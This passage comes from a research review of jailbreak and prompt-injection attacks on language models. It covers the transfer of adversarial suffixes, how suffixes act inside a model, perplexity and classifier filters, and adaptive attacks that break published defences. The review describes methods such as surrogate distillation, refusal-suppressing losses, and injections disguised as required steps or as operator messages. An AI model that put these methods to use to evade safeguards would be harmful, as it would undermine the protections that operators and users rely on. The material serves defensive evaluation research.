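| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble (any of these strings works) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row contains the best-known figures, though the paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. These figures are for an ensemble of four suffixes, three short ones and a long one made by joining them, and an instruction counts as a success if at least one suffix works on it. The highest rate for a single suffix was 79.6% on GPT-3.5, compared with 86.6% for the ensemble, and 34.5% on GPT-4. PaLM 2 had more chances to fail because the team checked eight replies to each prompt, or up to 32 per instruction,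 and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

This distinction may not matter to an attacker, who can paste in four strings almost as easily as one, but it matters for the claim that a single suffix defeats many models. A single suffix worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 and about a third of requests to GPT-4, but Claude 2 complied with only 8 of the 388 instructions. To get the paper's published example of a harmful answer from Claude 2, the researchers first had to lead the model through a word game.

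The suffixes also transferred less well if the search ran too long. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates kept falling slowly. The search had probably begun to exploit features specific to Vicuna and Guanaco.

### Vicuna's debt to ChatGPT

GPT-3.5's high rate may come from Vicuna's training data. Its developers used conversations with ChatGPT, which makes Vicuna in some sense a distilled copy, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer especially well between a model and its distilled copies. Zou and colleagues raised this possibility and warned that the low rates on newer models such as Claude 2 might be misleading. They suggested testing this by training surrogate models on Claude's outputs. One of their charts includes a suffix built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's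 outputs. It had the highest average success rate against a group of commercial models, but the average doesn't show whether the suffix worked better on Claude.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea more directly. They began by comparing 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they recorded which of 10,000 harmless prompts had the most similar internal representations. If $G$ is the set of neighbouring pairs of prompts in one model and $G'$ the set in another, the similarity of the two models is

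$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

They then tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests, with ten replies to each. The more strongly a jailbreak worked on one model, the more likely it was to work on a similar one. Some pairs of dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, but transfer was never weak between highly similar models.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so they made models more similar on purpose. In three experiments, they trained a surrogate from one family to imitate a target from another, using only the target's answers to harmless prompts. To preserve the surrogate's ability to refuse, they added some of its own refusals to the training data. Jailbreaks then transferred better from the surrogate to the target, including white-box attacks they built on the surrogate after training.

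These experiments make distillation a credible explanation for the 86.6% figure on GPT-3.5, although they can't show how much of that figure distillation accounts for. They also weaken any claim that a commercial model is safe because suffixes from unrelated open models fail on it. An attacker could train a better surrogate on the model's answers to innocent questions, and collecting those answers would look like normal use. However, the experiments targeted open models of at most 27 billion parameters, and a much larger commercial model may be harder to imitate.

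### Failed transfers and lucky suffixes

Meade and colleagues found much less transfer. They tried the original combinations of surrogates on 13 open models, with three suffixes for each combination, and used Llama Guard, a classifier of harmful content, to judge the replies. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco and to another open model, MPT, but the average increase in harmful replies was zero for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and for one version of Starling. Suffixes built on the smaller Llama 2 model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Even when the team attacked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 directly, harmful replies rose by only 4 percentage points on average.

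The resistant models had all learned from preferences between answers, through reinforcement learning or a related method, whereas the easier targets had only learned to imitate example answers. To examine the difference, the team trained a plain Llama 2 model to imitate the replies of Llama 2's chat version. When asked directly, the new model gave harmful replies to just 0.2% of requests across five test sets. But suffixes built on it began to work within the first few steps of the search. It had learned to refuse without acquiring the chat model's resistance to suffixes, so a high refusal rate on plain requests is no evidence of robustness.

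The title of Meade and colleagues' paper is confusing because it uses "universal" to mean transfer between models rather than across requests. They found that suffixes that worked on the imitation-trained models also worked on new instructions, including requests for hate speech, which was absent from the instructions used to build the suffixes. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

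Huang and colleagues (2024), in the workshop paper *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that a suffix built for one harmful request can work on many others. They built 50 suffixes on Llama 2, each for a single request, and the best worked on 92% of all the requests. Some of the 50 also transferred to other models, with success rates of up to 86% on the open model Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5.

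These findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues reported the best of 50 suffixes and Meade and colleagues the average of three. Suppose, for illustration, that one suffix in 20 is unusually strong. Three attempts would produce at least one strong suffix only 14% of the time ($1-0.95^{3}$), while 50 attempts would do so 92% of the time. Meade and colleagues explicitly do not deny that transferable suffixes exist, but they dispute that GCG finds them reliably. The average shows what a typical run of GCG achieves, but the best of 50 matters more to a developer because an attacker can discard the other 49.

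In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) built 100 suffixes, each for a single request, and picked out one that worked across many requests on a small Qwen model. They wanted more for their analysis, but they too had difficulty finding suffixes that were both universal and transferable.

A low success rate can also reflect a weak search. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on a new defence, found that GCG succeeded on 77% of requests to Mistral but only 5% of requests to Llama 3, even though each suffix was built for a single request with full access to the model. It attributes the difference to Llama 3's safety training. That is probably part of the explanation, but Huang and colleagues had already raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to over 56% by adding a term to the loss that suppresses refusal inside the model. Both attacks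 targeted the same model, so most of the apparent robustness in their test came from GCG's limitations.

### What a suffix does inside the model

A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction among these activations largely controls refusal. They located it by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector $r$ to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

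Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to study why some suffixes work on more requests than others. They built 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for every request in a set of 100. If $a$ is the activation for a request alone and $a_s$ the activation with the suffix added, the suffix's push away from refusal is

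$$\langle a,r\rangle-\langle a_s,r\rangle.$$

Suffixes with a stronger push succeeded more often on new requests in all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 35 on Llama 2 and by about 3.6 on the newer Llama 3.2. Similarity between the new request and the one the suffix was built for made little difference. Some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others.

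Ball and colleagues also changed GCG to reward a stronger push. On Llama 3.2 this raised the success rate from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, which is evidence that the push helps cause the attack to succeed, though the gain is small in absolute terms. Huang and colleagues got a much larger improvement from a similar idea. The difference may be partly because Ball and colleagues averaged over every suffix they built, including the many that did almost nothing.

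Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied attention, an earlier stage of the process, where a model combines information from different parts of a text. Using a small Gemma model, they built about 1,200 suffixes, each for one request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on at least 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

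The effect depended on a few positions in the text, namely the markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. When the researchers blocked attention from these markers to the suffix, the attacks almost always failed. When they copied the attention output at the markers from a successful attack into a failed one, the model usually complied. They measured the suffix's influence at the last of these positions as

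$$\frac{\langle Y_{\text{suffix}},Y_{\text{total}}\rangle}{\lVert Y_{\text{total}}\rVert^{2}},$$

where $Y_{\text{total}}$ is the full attention output in a given layer and $Y_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part that comes from the suffix. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly everything and the harmful request for almost nothing. The most universal suffixes had the greatest influence.

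This suggests why a single suffix can work on many requests. If the suffix outweighs the request as the reply begins, the request's content hardly affects whether the model refuses. The model can still answer the request afterwards, because each new token of the reply can draw on the user's message directly.

Both attackers and defenders can use this finding. When Ben-Tov and colleagues made the search favour suffixes with more influence inside the model, the suffixes became up to five times as universal. When they reduced that influence, attack success fell by at least half, with little harm to the model's ordinary performance. They did most of this work on a model with 2 billion parameters and checked the main results on two others, the larger of which had 8 billion.

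### Transfer to newer models

Ordinary GCG suffixes have transferred poorly to more recent commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used them as prompt injections against models that carry out tasks with software tools. The suffixes were built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and only those that worked on it were tested on other models. They succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes built to work on many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time.

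These rates are not directly comparable with the 86.6% of 2023, because this experiment used a different task and did not count an attack as successful if any one of four strings worked. They fit the finding that attacks transfer best between similar models. A Qwen model is a natural surrogate for a larger Qwen model but possibly a poor one for GPT-5. The experiment did not include surrogates trained to imitate the commercial models, so its results are not an upper limit on how well attacks can transfer.

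Changing the attack's objective can also make a large difference. Besides the result on Llama 3, Huang and colleagues report that suffixes built with their modified loss transferred to GPT-4o on 76% of test requests and to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 48%. Another version of the paper's abstract gives 22% for GPT-4o, perhaps because the two versions describe different stages of the attack. The lower figure is still well above what ordinary GCG achieved on GPT-5.

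Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is relatively hard to jailbreak, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama. Suffixes built on a vulnerable model are therefore a particularly lenient test of a more robust one.

Measured transfer also depends heavily on what counts as success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested a different kind of attack. Software evolved the attacks against one generation of Google's open Gemma models, and the study then tried them on the other three generations. They produced harmful content in 1.4–7.9% of cases. But when the study counted every reply that was not a refusal, the rates were 44–52% on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. The first version of the paper presented these higher figures as the rate of successful transfer.

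### Filtering out gibberish

GCG suffixes have an obvious weakness, which is that they look like nonsense. A filter can detect nonsense by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\log(\text{perplexity})=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A prompt's perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 5,000, as it might for random fragments of code and foreign words. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. It can also check a prompt in short stretches, so that a long, sensible request doesn't mask a short burst of gibberish.

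Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain AdvBench request. Almost no prompt with a GCG suffix got through on any of five open models. The filter also rejected about 6% of innocent prompts when it checked whole prompts and 9% when it checked short stretches. Jain and colleagues judged that losing roughly one harmless query in ten would be unacceptable, and suggested checking suspicious prompts further instead of discarding them.

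They then let the attacker adapt by including perplexity in the loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

A higher $\alpha$ makes the suffix more natural but leaves less room to optimise for a harmful reply. GCG balanced the two poorly. At the highest useful value of $\alpha$, the suffixes almost always passed the filter for whole prompts, but only about 20% passed the stricter one for short stretches, and they had lost most of their effect on the model. Halving the suffix's length raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of suffixes that passed the stricter filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter held up against the search methods of the time, but left open whether better ones would defeat it.

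Better attacks soon appeared. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a search that discards any candidate the filter would reject. It succeeded against Llama 2 protected by a perplexity filter set to let through 99.9% of ordinary text. This threshold would block far less ordinary text than the one Jain and colleagues chose, but it also leaves the attacker more strings to choose from.

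Some attacks barely raise perplexity. In a check of 21 examples, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that the BEAST attack increased average perplexity by 9 and maximum perplexity by only 2. Perplexity varied so much among the examples that any threshold would have missed many attacks or blocked many innocent texts. The paper concludes that a perplexity filter could be useful alongside other defences but is impractical alone.

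A newer approach is to train a classifier to recognise the suffixes. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, note that other researchers had already evaded perplexity detection by repeating parts of the prompt. Their own system divides a prompt into segments and deletes any that look like an adversarial suffix, leaving the chat model to refuse the bare request. It reduced the success rate of leading suffix attacks to below 4%. They trained the classifier on about 70% of roughly 420,000 suffixes made by GCG and its successors, so the 4% figure applies to strings of that kind. A jailbreak in ordinary sentences, such as the pupil's request for a story, contains no suffix for the system to delete.

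## Why fixed tests and adaptive attacks give opposite results

In February 2023, ChatGPT made fewer errors on adversarial questions than any other model Wang and colleagues tested. In July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that suffixes added to prompts made GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, comply with most forbidden requests. The table compares the two tests.

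| | Altered questions, February 2023 | Suffixes, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | ChatGPT, version of 13 February | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A reasonable attempt to carry out a forbidden request |
| Limits on the input | AdvGLUE's edits must leave the correct answer unchanged (ANLI has no originals) | The request stays the same, but any text may follow it |
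| Models used to build the attack | BERT and RoBERTa, which classify text | Vicuna and Guanaco, which are chat models |
| Access to the tested model while building the attack | None | None |
| Tries | One per question | Up to four strings per request |
| Score | Share of questions with a wrong label | Share of requests on which at least one string works |

The same model can produce both results. Suppose a model correctly labels 70 out of 100 misspelled film reviews, and complies with 85 out of 100 forbidden requests when someone adds a suffix to them. The first figure measures how well it understands distorted text, and the second measures how reliably it refuses. Wang and colleagues say their results, which mainly concern classification, have nothing to do with ChatGPT's robustness in online chat.

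Understanding distorted text may even make a model easier to attack. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one long string, the long string worked less often on GPT-4 than the short suffixes did. With the long string, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification instead of answering.

Zou and colleagues also suggest why nobody had built such an attack earlier. Previous attacks on text mostly tried to fool classifiers. The hard part was changing the text without changing its correct label, a restriction that attacks on refusals don't have.

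Strictly speaking, the suffix test on GPT-3.5 was not adaptive either, because the researchers did not adjust the suffixes to that model. In one small adaptive test, one of them reworded the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work. But the two sets of results differ mostly because the studies used different tasks. To measure what adaptation adds, researchers have to keep the model and task the same and change only the attack.

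Fixed tests also become less informative over time. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their suffixes before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. A model that blocks those examples will do well on a test made from them, even if an attacker could build new suffixes as easily as before.

### How much a failed attack proves

A month before the suffix paper, Carlini and colleagues tried to attack Vicuna with the best text attacks then available. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens in a conversation and had to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The ARCA method succeeded 6% to 8% of the time, depending on where in the prompt the changes were made, and the GBDA method succeeded at most 1% of the time. On GPT-2, an older model without safety training, ARCA succeeded 67% to 84% of the time.

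These results could mean that Vicuna's training had made it robust, or that the attacks were too weak to find its weaknesses. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues made a set of problems with known solutions. They looked for text that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". They then put up to a million different token sequences in front of the text and recorded any unusual continuations. If the preceding words are "The first name [", for example, the model may follow "Barack" with a closing bracket. They then tested whether the attacks could find some text that produced the unusual continuation.

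ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attacks were too weak to tell a robust model from a vulnerable one.

A simple calculation shows how little such a failure proves. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a model is robust, and let $q$ be the probability that the attack succeeds if the model is vulnerable. After a failed attack, the probability that the model is robust is

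$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

If $p$ is 50% and $q$ is 11%, a failed attack raises the probability that the model is robust to only 53%. If $q$ is 95%, a failed attack raises that probability to 95%. The 11% figure comes from GPT-2, and Carlini and colleagues expected chat models to be harder to attack, so the true value for Vicuna may have been lower. Treating a model as either robust or vulnerable is also a simplification, but the same reasoning applies to any particular weakness.

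The success of image attacks gave them another reason to blame the text attacks. Some open chat models also accept images, and an attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts. On four such systems, images altered this way produced toxic output every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed.

The suffix paper appeared the following month, with Carlini and Nasr among its authors. In one test, the new search made Vicuna output an exact harmful string 88% of the time, although the strings averaged 16 tokens. The set-ups also differed, since the earlier attacks had to work inside a longer conversation. Still, by the end of July, nobody could rely on the resistance Vicuna had shown in June.

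### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them.

All their attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next texts. The team did this in four ways:

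- **Gradients:** software uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, as GCG does. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the researchers train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they do well.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, using feedback from the defended system.
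- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, they used only the methods they thought most likely to work. In their view, a defence that fails against any one method is not robust.

**Prompting defences** add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which a model uses software tools and may encounter an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before helping the user. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because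 the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

The third prompting defence, RPO, uses software to find an instruction that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96%.

**Training defences** teach the model to resist examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained against prompt injection. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search raised this to 96%. StruQ, which also trains a model against injections, failed in every case, often because the attacker's text imitated a message from the system's operator. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request tested.

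Another team had a similar result against Circuit Breakers. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the team reached a 100% success rate on both released models by making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation. However, that attack changes the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which the user of an ordinary chat service cannot do.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on images. Training image classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks did not protect them from new ones. Training helped when developers searched for new attacks throughout, as Mądry and colleagues did, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

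**Filtering defences** use a separate detector to screen text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor at least 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block many genuine ones.

**Secret-knowledge defences** depend on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the detector fails to repeat the word, the text has probably redirected it. The attacker learned to write text that passed this check but still made the main model do a different task, such as looking for spam instead of judging sentiment. The main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence.

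MELON, the other defence of this kind, runs the main model twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the model tries to take the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the untrusted text. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any description of how MELON works. With a full description, it produced instructions that applied only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

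### The same tasks with and without adaptation

The AgentDojo tests provide the clearest evidence of how much adaptation strengthens an attack, because the researchers used the same models and tasks for both kinds of attack. The table gives success rates in per cent for AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and for the adaptive search, which could make up to 800 attempts on each task. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with each defence.

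| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
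| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

With no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive search succeeded on three quarters of the tasks. A developer who added any of these defences to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed test would see an attack success rate of zero and might credit the defence.

Prompting defences did worse against fixed attacks on Gemini than the 1% figure suggests. That figure comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, which already resisted most of the fixed attacks. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

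Spotlighting probably made the search attack harder on GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. In their tests, Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. With about 80 tasks per test, the margin of error on that 28-point difference is about 15 points. They believe that an attacker with more resources, such as several searches running in parallel, would still reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

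PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. It would need to block less before most businesses could use it, and nobody knows whether it would still hold up best after that change.

### What the human attackers added

Participants in the competition beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of these, while at least one participant succeeded on each of them.

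This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each challenge and the search ran only once. Nasr and colleagues think restarting the search several times would probably have helped it a lot. Only three people tried all 29 challenges. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Talented individuals and the search therefore did about equally well here, but the crowd found weaknesses that a single run of the search missed.

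Most of the crowd's attempts failed. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON failed completely by the per-challenge measure, but it made a typical submission far less likely to work. The results for other defences varied between models. With Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4 but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These shares depend on who took part and how often they submitted, and many submissions came from people with little experience.

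### Objections to the adaptive results

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and for some attacks they trained a model that had no safety training of its own. They also gave the search the detectors' confidence scores, which someone who sends a malicious email would not normally receive. The most obvious objection is that few real attackers have such resources. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but they argue that one that fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors doesn't meet that standard.

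*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) argues for testing against a limited attacker. It gives competing attacks the same number of queries, because queries cost money and a long series of suspicious ones may get the attacker noticed. It also allows attackers to change only their own message. Testing against a limited attacker and testing against a stronger one are both reasonable, but they measure different things. A bank that locks an account after five suspicious messages might learn more from a test with five attempts than from one with 800. It would still need to know that the attacker can't practise on a copy of the system elsewhere.

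Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive results also comes from the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of working at each independent attempt has an expected success rate of 1% with one attempt per task and 63% ($1-0.99^{100}$) with 100, even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. The standard fixed attack used a single template, while the search could make hundreds of attempts and learn from each, so comparing them doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of trying more often. Against MELON, the same kind of search succeeded 19 percentage points more often when it had a description of the defence, which gives some idea of how much that knowledge adds.

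Ranking the 12 defences by attack success rate would also be a mistake, because Nasr and colleagues mostly used the benchmark from each defence's original paper. A rate of 98% on harmful requests and a rate of 96% on office tasks measure different things. Nasr and colleagues warn against such comparisons. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that aren't comparable. The rates can still show that a defence failed on its own benchmark, but not that one failed defence is 2 points better than another.

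Finally, the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested do not include systems such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen tasks. But these systems can't do tasks where the next step depends on what the model reads. An assistant could look up a meeting and email a summary, but it couldn't follow a colleague's emailed list of errands.

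Nasr and colleagues also concede that detectors are easy to install, can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and are a useful but limited part of a broader defence. This makes sense if most attackers copy well-known prompts, because a fixed test measures how well a system copes with those attackers. The test is misleading when used to predict what a determined attacker can do.

### Defences tested adaptively in 2026

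Later work has mostly confirmed the gap. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a language model to write prompt injections using only a defended system's replies, and found leading defences still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes software that generates new injections for each defence, and reports that these succeeded at a meaningful rate against most defences that had stopped the fixed attack. It also reports that the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked effective.

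Some of the newer comparisons are weaker than they seem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. However, the fixed results come from 420 cases and the adaptive results from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, which may explain part of the increase. The test also used a small model with 4 billion parameters.

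Adaptive attacks aren't always strong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed this for image classifiers by breaking 13 recently published defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively. *SecOPD* (2026) gives an example from prompt injection. On one set of tasks, 28.9% of fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, but only 5.5% of attacks of a basic adaptive kind did. An attacker trained with PISmith succeeded 94.0% of the time, almost as often as against the undefended model (97.9%). A developer who stopped at the basic adaptive test would have had more confidence in the defence than one who ran only the fixed test.

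The same caution applies to *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which proposes a model that tracks where each piece of text came from. This defence cut GCG's success rate from 50.71% to 1.44%, and another white-box attack's from 47.81% to 0.87%. The attacks had full access to the defended model, which strengthens the result. But both are general methods from earlier papers, and Nasr and colleagues specifically criticise developers who run GCG without redesigning it for the defence being tested. An attacker who studied this defence might try to disguise the source of a text, which GCG was not designed to do.

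SecOPD, a defence that trains a model on its own responses to injections, has one of the more encouraging results. A PISmith attacker trained specifically against it succeeded only 9.0% of the time. This is a much better test than a list of old prompts, but it relies on one attack method with a known problem. PISmith learns from its successes, so it may learn very little if it rarely succeeds at first.

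*RAISED* (2026), a paper on another training defence, describes this happening. When its researchers ran PISmith against their defended models, in most cases the attacker never earned any reward. Instead of reporting a success rate of zero, they decided that a failed search is not evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks. Carlini and colleagues drew the same conclusion about Vicuna in 2023. The attacker against SecOPD succeeded 9.0% of the time, so its training did not fail completely, but a different attacker might find more texts that work.

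Combining several detectors raises a similar problem. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own detector, which compares incoming text with known attacks and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 out of 20 attacks, but none when the attacker knew which synonyms it recognised. In a separate test, attacks adapted to another of his detectors got past that detector every time, but his full set of detectors caught all 20. This is a reason to use more than one detector, but it doesn't show that the full set withstands adaptive attacks, because the 20 attacks were adapted to only one detector and were a fixed test for the others.

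The strongest results come from defences that don't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) had an automated attacker try to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. It tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret with their default safety settings, although Claude took longer. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

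If those attacks had been a random sample of all possible attacks, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.02%. An adaptive attacker doesn't choose at random, so this limit applies only to attacks like the ones tried. The task is also unusually well suited to a filter, because a program can search a reply for a known password but has no simple way to recognise bad medical advice or a misleading summary.

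*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tests both kinds of protection in one system. A formal proof guarantees that untrusted text can't authorise an action, while an unproven defence is meant to stop such text from influencing what the model writes. In a small test of 30 scenarios with ten attempts each, the unproven defence stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The attacks that got past it made the model write a translation or a haiku instead of the answer the user wanted, but the guarantee held throughout and none of them made the model carry out an action.

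## Robustness measured as the cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, but some of their searches could make hundreds of attempts on each task. An attack that takes that much effort is a smaller threat than one that works on the first attempt. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. When they rate a safe, for instance, they assume that a burglar could eventually open it and measure how long that would take.

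Two models can have the same attack success rate and very different work factors. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds half the time on one model and 5% of the time on another. If the attacker can make 100 attempts per request, the success rate per request is practically 100% on the first model and 99.4% on the second. But if each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the average cost of the first success is

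$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

The attacker needs two attempts on average against the first model and 20 against the second, so the second model's work factor is ten times as high.

The number of tokens used per attempt also varies. Xu and colleagues measured it for different jailbreaks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. CodeAttacker, which disguises a request as a programming task, used about 900 tokens per request and succeeded 57.5% of the time. LLM-Adaptive, which searches for an effective wording, used about 444,000 tokens and succeeded 97% of the time. That is roughly 1,500 tokens per success for CodeAttacker and 458,000 for LLM-Adaptive. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request may have to use LLM-Adaptive, but one with many requests to choose from would get more successes per token with CodeAttacker.

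### Computation needed to reach 50% risk

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, they use. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. The total includes the operations used by the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge model that checks each reply.

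Each attack gets up to ten steps per request and stops at its first success. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests on which it succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ the average computation it has used per request by then. The risk-compute curve plots $R(\lambda)$ against $\bar{C}(\lambda)$. The compute to 50% risk is the point at which the attack has worked on half the requests:

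$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : R(\lambda)\geq 0.5\}.$$

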